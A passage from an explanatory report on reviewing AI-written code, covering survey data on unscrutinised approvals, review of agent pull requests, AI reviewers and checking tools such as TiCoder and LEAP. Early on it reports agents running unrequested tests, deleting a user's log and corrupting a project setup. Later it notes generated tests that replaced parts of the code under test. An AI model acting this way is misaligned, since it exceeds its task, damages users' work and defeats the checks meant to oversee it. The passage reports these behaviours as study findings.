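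Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make respondents more careful either. Of those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which could have affected both how many problems they heard about and how many requests they approved.

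Approving a familiar, harmless command without studying it can be sensible, and the survey didn't ask whether any of these approvals had caused damage. Kumar and colleagues saw damage in their sessions. One agent ran unrequested tests and deleted the log a participant was reading. Another ran so many commands that it corrupted the project's setup, and the participant had to abandon the issue.

Respondents who inspected diffs were less likely to approve actions without scrutiny for four of the seven types, including destructive commands and access to private data. The researchers suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to examine, but people who inspect diffs may just be more careful in general.

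### Who reviews agent-written pull requests?

On public projects, people now review most of the agent-written pull requests that get merged. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) found that over 50% of merged agent-written pull requests on the GitHub projects they followed had no human review in mid-2025. By early 2026 the share had fallen to about 14%, close to the rate for pull requests written by people. Agent-written pull requests still got less discussion than human-written ones, and people merged them several times faster.

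Agarwal and colleagues found that agent-written pull requests get more independent review than human-written ones if the developer who started the agent counts as a reviewer, and less if she counts as the author. For 40.1% of agent-written pull requests, she was the only person who examined the change. The comparable figure for human-written ones was 21.5%. She didn't write the code, so she could count as an independent reviewer. But she did write the request, and if it was unclear, she may read the code with the same assumptions she made when writing the request.

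They contrast their results with *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) by Yu and colleagues, who found that individual reviewers approved more agent-written code and commented less over time. Both findings could be true if more pull requests now get some human review but each reviewer looks less closely, or if reviewers comment less because the code has improved.

Other studies disagree on basic facts, such as whether agents' pull requests are larger than people's and whether projects accept them less often. One reason is that agents leave different traces. For *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026), Robbes, Matricon and colleagues searched GitHub in October 2025 for signs of each tool. In the names of branches (separate copies of a project on which people prepare changes), they found about 2.1 million matches for Codex but only about 20,700 for Claude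 Code. They found Claude Code mostly in the author details of commits, where it had about 2.7 million matches. A study that identifies agents by branch name will therefore mostly describe Codex. The tools also change quickly, so the same search a year later may find a different mix.

### When an AI tool reviews the code

Many projects have also added AI tools that comment on pull requests, whoever wrote the code. *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.02 million reviewed pull requests from 207 open-source projects, up to February 2026. It compared three periods in each project: before AI reviewers, with simpler reviewers based on language models, and after the project began using agents that can search its code and run tools.

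| How the project adopted AI reviewers | Days to a decision per 1,000 changed lines, before AI | With agents |
|---|---|---|
| Gradually | 8.5 | 6.0 |
| Little use at first, then rapidly with agents | 10.4 | 5.9 |
| Heavily from the start | 5.4 | 5.3 |

The first two falls are statistically significant, but they don't show that reviewers spent less time reading. The measured time runs from the opening of the pull request to the final decision, and most of it may be waiting. The time per 1,000 lines also falls when changes get larger. If a team takes two days to decide on a 200-line change, the figure is ten days per 1,000 lines, but if it takes two days on a 400-line change, the figure is five.

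When an agent started the review or several agents took part, the agents usually posted a summary of the change and a person replied with one short comment. In one example, the project merged the change after the person wrote, "I cannot reproduce the bug, but the change looks very reasonable to me." The agent saved this reviewer some work, but the comment doesn't show that anyone confirmed that the change fixed the bug.

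Zhong and colleagues also looked for "review smells", warning signs such as very large changes or missing descriptions. At least one smell appeared in 69% to 76% of pull requests that only people reviewed, and in 78% to 94% of those with AI reviewers. The researchers conclude that faster decisions did not bring better reviews.

Most of the difference came from one smell, which occurs when the same reviewer handles at least half of an author's pull requests. It affected 16% of pull requests with only human reviewers and 53% of those with agents. A tool that comments on every pull request will trigger it automatically. Relying on one tool may well narrow the range of problems that reviewers notice, as the researchers suggest, but the smell doesn't measure how many faults they missed.

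### What developers report in surveys

Surveys reach many more people than observational studies, but several of the companies that fund the surveys sell tools for checking code. Most of the surveys also ask whether people spend "more" time on review, without measuring how much.

The largest survey is run annually by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site that competes with AI assistants for programmers' questions. More than 49,000 developers from 177 countries took part in 2025, according to Computing's *Stack Overflow developer survey identifies "trust gap" in AI development tools*. Waters (2026) points out in *Stack Overflow Survey* that the company recruited mainly through its own channels, so its keenest users were more likely to respond.

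Stack Overflow's *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025) reports that 29% of developers trust the accuracy of AI, down from 40% in previous years. The share who distrust it rose from 31% in 2024 to 46%, according to The Letter Two's *Developer Confidence in AI Is Dropping, Even as Use Rises* (2025). AlgeriaTech's *The paradox defining the 2026 developer* reports that 66% are frustrated by answers that are "almost right, but not quite" and 45% by the time it takes to debug AI code.

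Trust may have fallen because developers started using the tools for harder work or because more sceptics began using them, not necessarily because the code got worse. The figures also come from a time when fewer people used agents. *From Delegation to Action Approval* cites agent use of 31% in the 2025 survey and 59% in a smaller follow-up in April 2026. Stack Overflow has since run its 2026 survey, but the answers about AI use are not directly comparable with those from 2025 because, as Our World in Data notes, the question changed to "Do you currently use AI tools or AI agents in your role at work?"

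The next table covers four surveys by or for companies that sell development tools. They appear in Sonar's *State of Code Developer Survey report* (2026), Kerner's *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders say...* (2026), *Survey Surfaces Impact AI Coding Tools Are Having on DevOps Workflows*, and a report by the security company Black Duck.

| Sponsor and its products | Respondents | Question, paraphrased | Answer |
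|---|---|---|---|
| Sonar, automated code checking | Over 1,100 developers in October 2025, some from Sonar's own community | Do you check AI-assisted code before committing it? | 48% always do |
| Sonar | The same | Does AI code take more effort to review than a colleague's? | 38% say it does |
| CodeRabbit, AI code review | 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the US and Europe, of whom 325 finished | What is the biggest bottleneck in delivering software? | 45% say review capacity |
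| CodeRabbit | The same | Has review become slower or faster since you adopted AI? | 38% slower, 25% faster |
| Perforce, development tools | 206 IT leaders and executives | How has developers' work changed? | 57% report more time on review, standards and quality oversight |
| Black Duck, security testing | 831 engineers and operations staff in March 2026 | How much time do AI assistants save? | Eight hours a week on average |

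Sonar also reports that 96% of developers don't fully trust AI code to work correctly. This figure is hard to interpret without a comparison, because few careful developers would fully trust a colleague's code either. In the same survey, 38% said AI code is harder to review than a colleague's, but most respondents did not say so. The 52% who don't "always" check AI code may still check it most of the time.

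Other answers to the CodeRabbit survey, which the publication LeadDev ran, show that people use the word "review" loosely. Kerner reports that 82% said developers manually review most or all AI code before merging it. But 58% said they understand the code's intent and not every detail, and 11% said they mostly check that it runs and passes its tests. CodeRabbit, which sponsored the survey, benefits if companies believe that people can't keep up. *From Delegation to Action Approval*, a study by university researchers, found a similar gap between reviewing code and reading all of it, so CodeRabbit's interest probably doesn't explain the result.

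A survey by Harness, which sells software delivery tools, is harder to interpret. ITPro's *AI might help speed up software development but 81 percent of devs* reports that 81% of developers spend more time in code reviews than before they had AI tools. Organisations also estimated that 31% of developers' time goes on "invisible work", such as reviewing AI code, fixing bugs and switching between tools. Teams don't track this work, so the 31% can't come from their records. The figure also covers much more than review.

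Kerner also cites a survey by the outsourcing company BairesDev, in which 67% of developers said they spend more time reviewing AI code than a year earlier. In the same survey, the share who use AI to write at least half of their code rose from 12% to 42%. With that much more AI code to review, developers would spend more time on it even if each review had become quicker.

Subtracting one survey's hours from another's would be a mistake. For example, Appfire's *68% spend 4+ hours a week correcting AI's output* reports that 68% of engineering teams spend at least four hours a week reviewing or correcting AI output. Black Duck's average saving of eight hours comes from different people and may already account for that work.

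### Where the figure of 11.4 hours comes from

Many articles repeat that developers now spend 11.4 hours a week reviewing AI code and 9.8 hours writing new code. Fuqua, in *Algorithm Blues 50*, attributes these figures to a survey of nearly 2,900 developers in 320 organisations in early 2026. In *The Review Bottleneck*, code-board rounds the sample up to nearly 3,000.

The figures probably come from Digital Applied's *AI Coding Tool Adoption 2026* (2026), a company blog post that matches the description. It reports the company's survey of 2,847 developers in 320 agencies and in-house teams. The survey covered weekly hours by type of work, so the figures are most likely the developers' own estimates.

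In a 40-hour week, 11.4 hours would be 28.5% of working time. In the screen recordings from METR's early-2025 trial, the share was about 9%. Agents may have raised the share since then, but the same trial showed that people are poor at estimating how AI affects their time. The 11.4 hours is a guess by many people and should not be treated as a measurement.

### Is review now the bottleneck?

Those who see review as the bottleneck argue that an agent can produce many more changes than a developer could write, while the number of people available to review them stays about the same. Agarwal and colleagues analysed 3,100 blog posts, articles and online discussions, and found that practitioners' arguments usually start with this point. When the load rises, reviewers can spend more of the week reviewing or look less closely at each change. Many practitioners report skimming, and some say the work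 wears them out.

The strongest evidence is Chen and Stratton's study of firms that adopted agents. Pull requests at these firms increased and reviews slowed, but the number of finished issues did not clearly rise.

Others argue that better models and automated review will remove much of the need for human reviewers. CodeRabbit's chief executive told Kerner that most of the company's low-risk changes ship without human review. The company tracks the defects each engineer introduces, and anyone who ships risky changes without asking for a review needs human review until their record improves.

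Simple arithmetic shows what each side is assuming. The hours of human review a team needs are:

hours = number of changes × share that a person reviews × hours per review

Suppose a team reviews 100 changes a week at half an hour each, or 50 hours in total. With agents, the team produces 150 changes a week, and review time rises to 75 hours. If automated checks handle the safest 60%, people review only the remaining 60 changes, which takes 30 hours. But those changes are likely to be the difficult ones. If each takes an hour, review takes 60 hours, more than before the team used agents.

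Skipping human review also lets some faults through. Whether a review is worth the time depends on how likely a fault is and how much work it would cause if missed. Suppose a review takes half an hour and finds half of all faults. If a missed fault in a settings page causes ten hours of work, the review is worthwhile only when more than 10% of such changes are faulty. If a missed fault in the payment system causes 200 hours of work, the review is worthwhile when more than 0.5% of changes are faulty.

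Better models make faults less likely, so more changes don't need human review. To decide which changes can skip it, a team has to know roughly how often its changes are faulty and which ones are risky. In the LeadDev survey, only 22% said their organisations track defects that reach production, and 68% said reviewers don't consistently know which changes need closer attention.

An automated reviewer can also repeat the mistake it is supposed to find. In the survey, 47% of the respondents said their organisations rely on agents to review code that the same agents wrote. In the email example, an agent that misread the request could approve its own code and point to its passing test. A separate reviewer would help only if it had the original requirement to compare with the code.

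On the evidence so far, review seems to be slowing many teams down. The main argument for automated review is that it speeds up decisions, but Zhong and colleagues' data can't show whether those faster decisions let more faults through. Automated review could become easier to justify as models improve, especially for small changes that are easy to undo.

Human review might still be useful even if the fault rate were very low. Agarwal and colleagues theorize, but have not yet tested, that people learn how a system works by reviewing changes to it and become worse reviewers when they stop. *From Delegation to Action Approval* cites the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge on the related point that people get less practice at catching failures when an automated system fails less often.

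## Which tools and habits lower the cost of checking?

The best evidence supports confirming a few small examples before reading any code. In one experiment, programmers identified the correct version of a generated function 84% of the time when a tool first showed them two examples to accept or reject, and 40% of the time without it. Other tools have made checking feel easier but have not been shown to make it more accurate. Tests and reviews by a model can reduce how much code developers read, but they may repeat the mistake of the model that wrote the code.

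### Showing values as the code runs

To see what happens inside a function, a developer usually adds print statements, runs the program and matches each printed value to a line of code. Live programming does this automatically. In *Validating AI-Generated Code with Live Programming*, Ferdowsi, Huang and colleagues (2023) built a Python editor called LEAP to test whether live programming helps people check generated code. LEAP offers five suggestions in a side panel. When the developer previews one, LEAP inserts it into the file, shows the variables' values beside each line and updates them with every edit.

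Suppose a function has to find the most common pair of neighbouring letters in a strand of DNA, and choose the alphabetically first pair if there is a tie. For the strand "gtgtagag", a faulty version returns "gt". That looks plausible, and few people would count the pairs by hand. But LEAP would also show the counts inside the function:

gt: 2, tg: 1, ta: 1, ag: 2, ga: 1

The developer can now see that "gt" and "ag" are tied, so the answer should be "ag".

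Seventeen people, 15 of them students, tried a task like this one and another that involved calculating statistics from a table of dogs. Eight used an editor that showed live values, and nine used the same editor with an ordinary "Run" button instead. They had ten minutes per task. All five suggestions for the letter-pair task were wrong, while two of the five for the dog table were right.

All six failures to judge the suggestions occurred in the group without live values. Three people submitted faulty letter-pair code that they thought was correct. One of them never ran it, and another relied partly on a false comment that the code resolved ties alphabetically. The other three failures were on the dog table, where people ran out of time before they finished checking. Ferdowsi and colleagues call this under-reliance, although these people hadn't rejected correct code.

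The result is promising but not conclusive. On each task, one group had three failures and the other had none, a difference that would happen by chance about one time in five. The groups also didn't differ significantly in speed or confidence.

Live values did change how people worked. Five of the eight people who had them found the tie by looking at values inside the function, compared with one in the other group. On the dog table, people with live values spent 14% of their time in the suggestions panel, compared with 30% for the others. They also reported lower workload on four of five NASA-TLX scales. Reported workload was no lower on the letter-pair task, perhaps because most of the effort there went into fixing the fault. Live values help with a repair mainly when the developer already has a possible fix in mind.

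LEAP shows only how code behaves on the input the developer provides. If her sample strand contained no tie, every value would look right. The program must also be complete enough to run on a small input, which rules out much of the work people now give to agents.

### Confirming small examples

A tool called TiCoder chooses the inputs for the developer. Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, describe how it works:

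1. The developer describes a function in plain English.
2. A model writes several versions of the function and a set of possible tests, each with an input and an expected output.
3. TiCoder runs every test on every version.
4. It shows the developer the test that divides the versions most evenly, and she says whether the expected output is right.
5. It discards the versions that disagree with her answer, and may ask about another test.
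6. She receives the remaining versions and the tests she approved.

For the underscore function, TiCoder might prompt the developer to say whether "aa_bb_cc" should return True. If she answers "no", it discards every version that returns True for that input before she has read any of them.

TiCoder counts how many versions of the code pass each test and how many fail, then scores the test by dividing the smaller number by the larger. If six of 12 versions pass, the score is 6 ÷ 6 = 1, and either answer from the developer removes six versions. If 11 pass, the score is 1 ÷ 11, or about 0.09, and the answer removes only one version if the majority is right.

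In the user study, 15 programmers, most of them PhD students, looked for the one correct solution to a short Python problem among five candidates. They each did three tasks, using a different assistant for each one. With one assistant, they saw all five candidates immediately. With another, they first accepted or rejected two tests, and with the third, they typed the expected outputs themselves.

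| Average result | All five versions | Judging two tests | Typing two outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 40% | 84% | 64% |
| Time | 328 seconds | 284 seconds | 254 seconds |
| Workload (0–100) | 45.5 | 28.0 | 29.5 |

The gain in accuracy was statistically significant only for judging tests. Both forms of TiCoder significantly reduced workload, and neither significantly changed the time.

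People who answered the questions correctly had three or four versions left to choose from, so a random guess would have been right 25% to 33% of the time instead of 20%. That difference doesn't explain the gain. The tests may also have helped people understand the task, since some struggled with the phrase "increasing contiguous subsequence" until they had an example. A developer who writes her own request already knows what she means, so she might benefit less.

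TiCoder's main weakness is that a wrong answer from the user discards the correct code. One task was to find the smallest number missing from a list, counting from 0. For the list 1, 2, 4, 6, the correct output is 0, and everyone who saw a test with that output accepted it. When people had to type the output themselves, half put 3. Fakhoury and colleagues recommend letting users skip questions they are unsure about.

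The scoring rule also fails when every version of the code has the same fault. Suppose the shop should give a discount on ten or more items, but every version gives it only on more than ten. All the versions then return the same result for an order of exactly ten, so the one test that would reveal the fault scores zero and TiCoder ranks it last.

Developers can get some of TiCoder's benefit without the tool by including a correct test in their request. When Fakhoury and colleagues tested an older model, GPT-4-32k, on a set of basic Python problems, its first answer was correct 67.1% of the time. Adding one correct test to the request raised this to 78.3%. Using TiCoder instead to ask a simulated user one question, which the user always answered correctly, raised it to 81.6%.

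### Checking a description of the program

An English description of code can cover the whole program, while examples show what it does on only a few inputs. *Guiding Human Validation of LLM-Generated Code via Verifiable Literate Programming* (Yuan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that turns generated code into detailed English and asks the user about the lines most likely to be wrong.

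One study began by examining the bugs that current models produce. On 148 difficult Python tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 produced 203 bugs and DeepSeek V4 Flash produced 191. Two experienced programmers then judged whether a reader who did not know Python could recognise each bug from a description.

| | Claude Opus 4.7 | DeepSeek V4 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Bugs studied | 203 | 191 |
| Recognisable from a description | 169 (83%) | 156 (82%) |

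The faulty line and a few lines around it were enough to identify 86% to 90% of the recognisable bugs. The most common cause, behind 44% to 47% of them, was a request that left something unspecified. For example, the code might drop records that the user wanted to keep, or return a default value when the user expected an error message. Bugs that the description couldn't reveal mostly involved details of Python and its libraries.

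These figures show that the bugs were visible, but a user might still miss them. The two programmers knew what to look for because they had the failed tests and error messages.

Verifiable literate programming starts from code that a model has already written:

1. Fixed rules translate most of the code into structured English. A model describes the parts that would otherwise be hard to read, such as calls to libraries.
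2. A model links each requirement in the request to the matching lines of the description.
3. It looks for missing steps, unrequested steps, wrong values and choices that the request left open.
4. The user sees the doubtful lines with a question about each. She can accept the suggested change, keep the line or explain what she wants.
5. The model updates the code, and automatic checks look for misused library functions and for inputs that break any conditions the user has approved.

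The fixed rules matter because a model that summarises code freely may describe what the code should do instead of what it does. In the shop example, the description might read "If items > 10, price = price * 0.9", with the question "Should an order of exactly ten items get the discount?" The shop's owner could answer that without knowing how to program.

For the main evaluation, Yuan and colleagues replaced the user with a language model that had access to a correct solution. The share of tasks with fully correct code rose from 28.7–73.2% to 65.4–93.5%, depending on the model and the type of task. Without the linking step, GPT-5.4's result on a set of hard tasks fell from 91.9% to 72.3%. Real users probably gain less, because they don't have the solution in front of them and they get tired.

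Eight people also tried the method, four of them programmers and four with little programming experience. Each did two tasks with it and six more with three other methods, including TiCoder. They gave it the highest ratings for finding problems, understanding the code and feeling confident about using it, and rated it less laborious than TiCoder. It slowed them down on short tasks. On longer ones it produced more correct code than the faster methods, but the comparison is rough because each method had only 16 attempts.

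The number of questions could become a burden. With GPT-5.4, the method generated about nine questions per general programming task, and about two-thirds of them led to a change in the code. For programs based on finance papers, it produced 86 per program, roughly one for every four lines, and only 55% led to a change. At 20 seconds each, answering 86 questions would take almost half an hour.

The method also can't produce questions about requirements that neither the request nor the model's knowledge suggests. In one failed task, the benchmark required the program to use a particular logging tool that the request never mentioned. In other cases, the user gave the right answer, but the model failed to repair the code.

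### Highlighting uncertain code

A simpler idea is to highlight code where the model's predictions were least certain. Models write code in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assign each possible token a probability. An editor could shade the tokens in the code that had the lowest probabilities, much as a spellchecker underlines possible misspellings.

Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023) found in *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* that highlighting the tokens to which a model gave a low probability didn't help programmers. A low probability often means only that there were many good options, as when a model has to name a new variable. A model can also assign a high probability to a mistake.

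The researchers compared these probability-based highlights with highlights based on what programmers actually change. Before the main study, six other programmers per task corrected the same faulty code, and the researchers marked every token that at least four of them had edited. One piece of code, for converting numbers to base 7, added an unnecessary 0 to every answer. The edit-based highlights marked only that 0, while the probability-based ones marked correct words such as "class" and "return".

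Thirty employees of a technology company each corrected three short programs that Codex generated in June 2022. One program had no highlights, and the other two each had a different type of highlight.

| Average result | No highlights | Low probability | Likely edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests passed | 38.3% | 30.0% | 50.0% |
| Minutes (limit of 10) | 9.3 | 9.6 | 8.6 |
| Workload (0–100) | 49.5 | 46.4 | 43.5 |

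People were significantly faster with likely edits highlighted than with low-probability tokens highlighted, but not clearly faster than with no highlights. The differences in accuracy and workload could be due to chance. Accuracy is also hard to interpret because the scores depend heavily on who finished within the time limit. Without highlights, 70% of people ran out of time, compared with 44% when they saw likely edits highlighted.

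The edit-based highlights also had an advantage because people had already corrected exactly the same code. A real tool would have to predict edits to new code.

Good highlights may also make people careless about the rest of the code. Deleting the highlighted 0 was enough to pass the tests, but the program still failed in one unusual case. Three of the nine people who saw the edit-based highlights made this mistake, compared with two of the 11 who saw none. These groups are too small to show that highlighting caused over-reliance, but the example shows that accurate highlights can leave a fault unmarked.

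### Tests and reviews by a model

Developers can also have a model write the tests, but the tests may be based on the same misinterpretation of the request as the code, as in the email example. This is more likely when the model is given the faulty code.

Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, had five models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, solve Python tasks, and kept the solutions that ran but gave wrong answers. They compared tests the models wrote before any code with tests written after the faulty code. The tests written first found 25% of the faults, compared with about 14% for those written after. Asking the models to reason step by step made no difference. The researchers attribute the gap to the faulty code becoming part of the text from which the model predicts the tests.

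Tests therefore work better when the model writes them from the requirements, before it writes any code. This takes no extra work, but such tests would still have missed three-quarters of the faults in the study. Those faults were chosen to be hard to find, and the models were mostly small and cheap, so the results could be better in everyday use.

*Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026) reports that when models were given buggy code, only about 3% of the tests they wrote exposed the bug. This doesn't conflict with the 14%, which is a share of faults, because one good test among 30 is enough to reveal a fault.

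Bad tests can also create work. *How well LLM-based test generation techniques perform with newer LLM versions?* (2026) found that only 40% to 50% of generated tests were usable. When a test didn't run, the models sometimes added code that replaced part of the program under test. In *Quality Assessment of Python Tests Generated by Large Language Models* (2025), most of the 151 errors found were wrong expectations about what the code should do. A developer who trusts such a test could spend an hour looking for a fault that doesn't exist.

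Reviews by a model carry a similar risk. Suppose the reviewer shares a fraction s of the author model's mistakes, and misses a fraction m of the others. The fraction of faults that survives the review is:

s + (1 − s) × m

A reviewer that shares none of the code-writing model's mistakes might miss 20% of its faults. If the reviewer instead shares 40% of those mistakes, it misses all of that 40% and 20% of the rest, or 52% in total (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.2). A company that tests the reviewer on bugs from other sources would measure a 20% miss rate and could badly overestimate how well the reviewer checks code from the company's own model.

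Using a different model to review the code might reduce shared mistakes, but the two models may still make the same assumption about what a vague request leaves out.

### Checking a specification instead of the code

A test covers only the inputs it contains, while a machine-checked proof can cover every input within stated limits. A person or a model writes a specification, which states precisely what must be true of the program. A model then writes a proof that the code meets the specification, and a small program called a proof checker verifies every step.

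In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) argues that language models are well suited to writing proofs that a program can check. An invalid proof does no harm, because the checker rejects it and the model has to try again. He would rather have the AI prove its code correct than have people review it.

Formally verifying software used to take experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone undetected for years. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) reports that the proofs total 180 million lines, or about 1.5 million per library. That is more than anyone could read, but a proof checker can check them, so nobody has to.

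People still have to read what the proofs claim. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that the proofs cover 239 small test programs that feed input to the libraries. Each program will finish without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion, as long as the input is under 64 MB and the computer behaves like the researchers' model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. A developer who calls the library differently, or runs it on another processor, has to decide whether the guarantee still applies.

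Not crashing is a useful property to prove because it is much the same for every library, so nobody has to write down what each one should do. But an image library that returned the wrong colours without crashing would still pass. The proofs can therefore replace much of the checking for crashes and memory errors, which are a major source of security flaws, but developers still have to check whether a program does what it should.

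Before anyone can prove that a program is correct, someone has to specify what it should do. If the shop's specification mistakenly says "more than ten items", a proof will show only that the code applies this wrong rule to every possible order. Yuan and colleagues also note that formal tools can't check whether a property matches what the user wants.

How much effort this saves depends on whether specifications are easier to check than code. They probably are for sorting a list, because the result must be in order and contain the same items as before, however complicated the sorting method is. For a web page, a full specification might be as long as the code. People also may not check specifications well. In Kaufman and Murali's experiment, programmers judging one-line assertions recognised only about half of the wrong ones.

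### Better judgement or just less effort?

The table compares the approaches that researchers have tested with users. "Unclear" means that any difference could be due to chance.

| Approach | People | Accuracy | Time | Workload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP | 17 | Unclear, though all six failures were without it | Unclear | Lower on one of two tasks |
| TiCoder, judging tests | 15 | **Higher** | Unclear | Lower |
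| TiCoder, typing outputs | 15 | Unclear | Unclear | Lower |
| Highlighting low-probability tokens | 30 | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Highlighting likely edits | 30 | Unclear | Faster than the other highlights, but not clearly faster than none | Unclear |
| Verifiable literate programming | 8 | More correct code, but a very small sample | Slower on short tasks | Rated less laborious than TiCoder |

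Only one version of TiCoder, the one in which people judged tests, clearly improved their judgement of the code. It also reduced their workload, and since they judged the code better, the work didn't feel easier just because they were checking less carefully. People reported less effort with LEAP and the other version of TiCoder, but the studies were too small to show whether they judged the code any better. The highlights based on generation probability had no clear benefit.

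Generated tests, model reviewers and proofs aren't in the table because they have been studied by running programs rather than by watching people check code. They may save more effort than any of the tools above, since a developer can skip reading the code entirely, but a misunderstanding shared by the code and the check then does more harm.

In the 2024 eye-tracking study, telling participants that Copilot had written the code seemed to improve their results but make the work feel harder.
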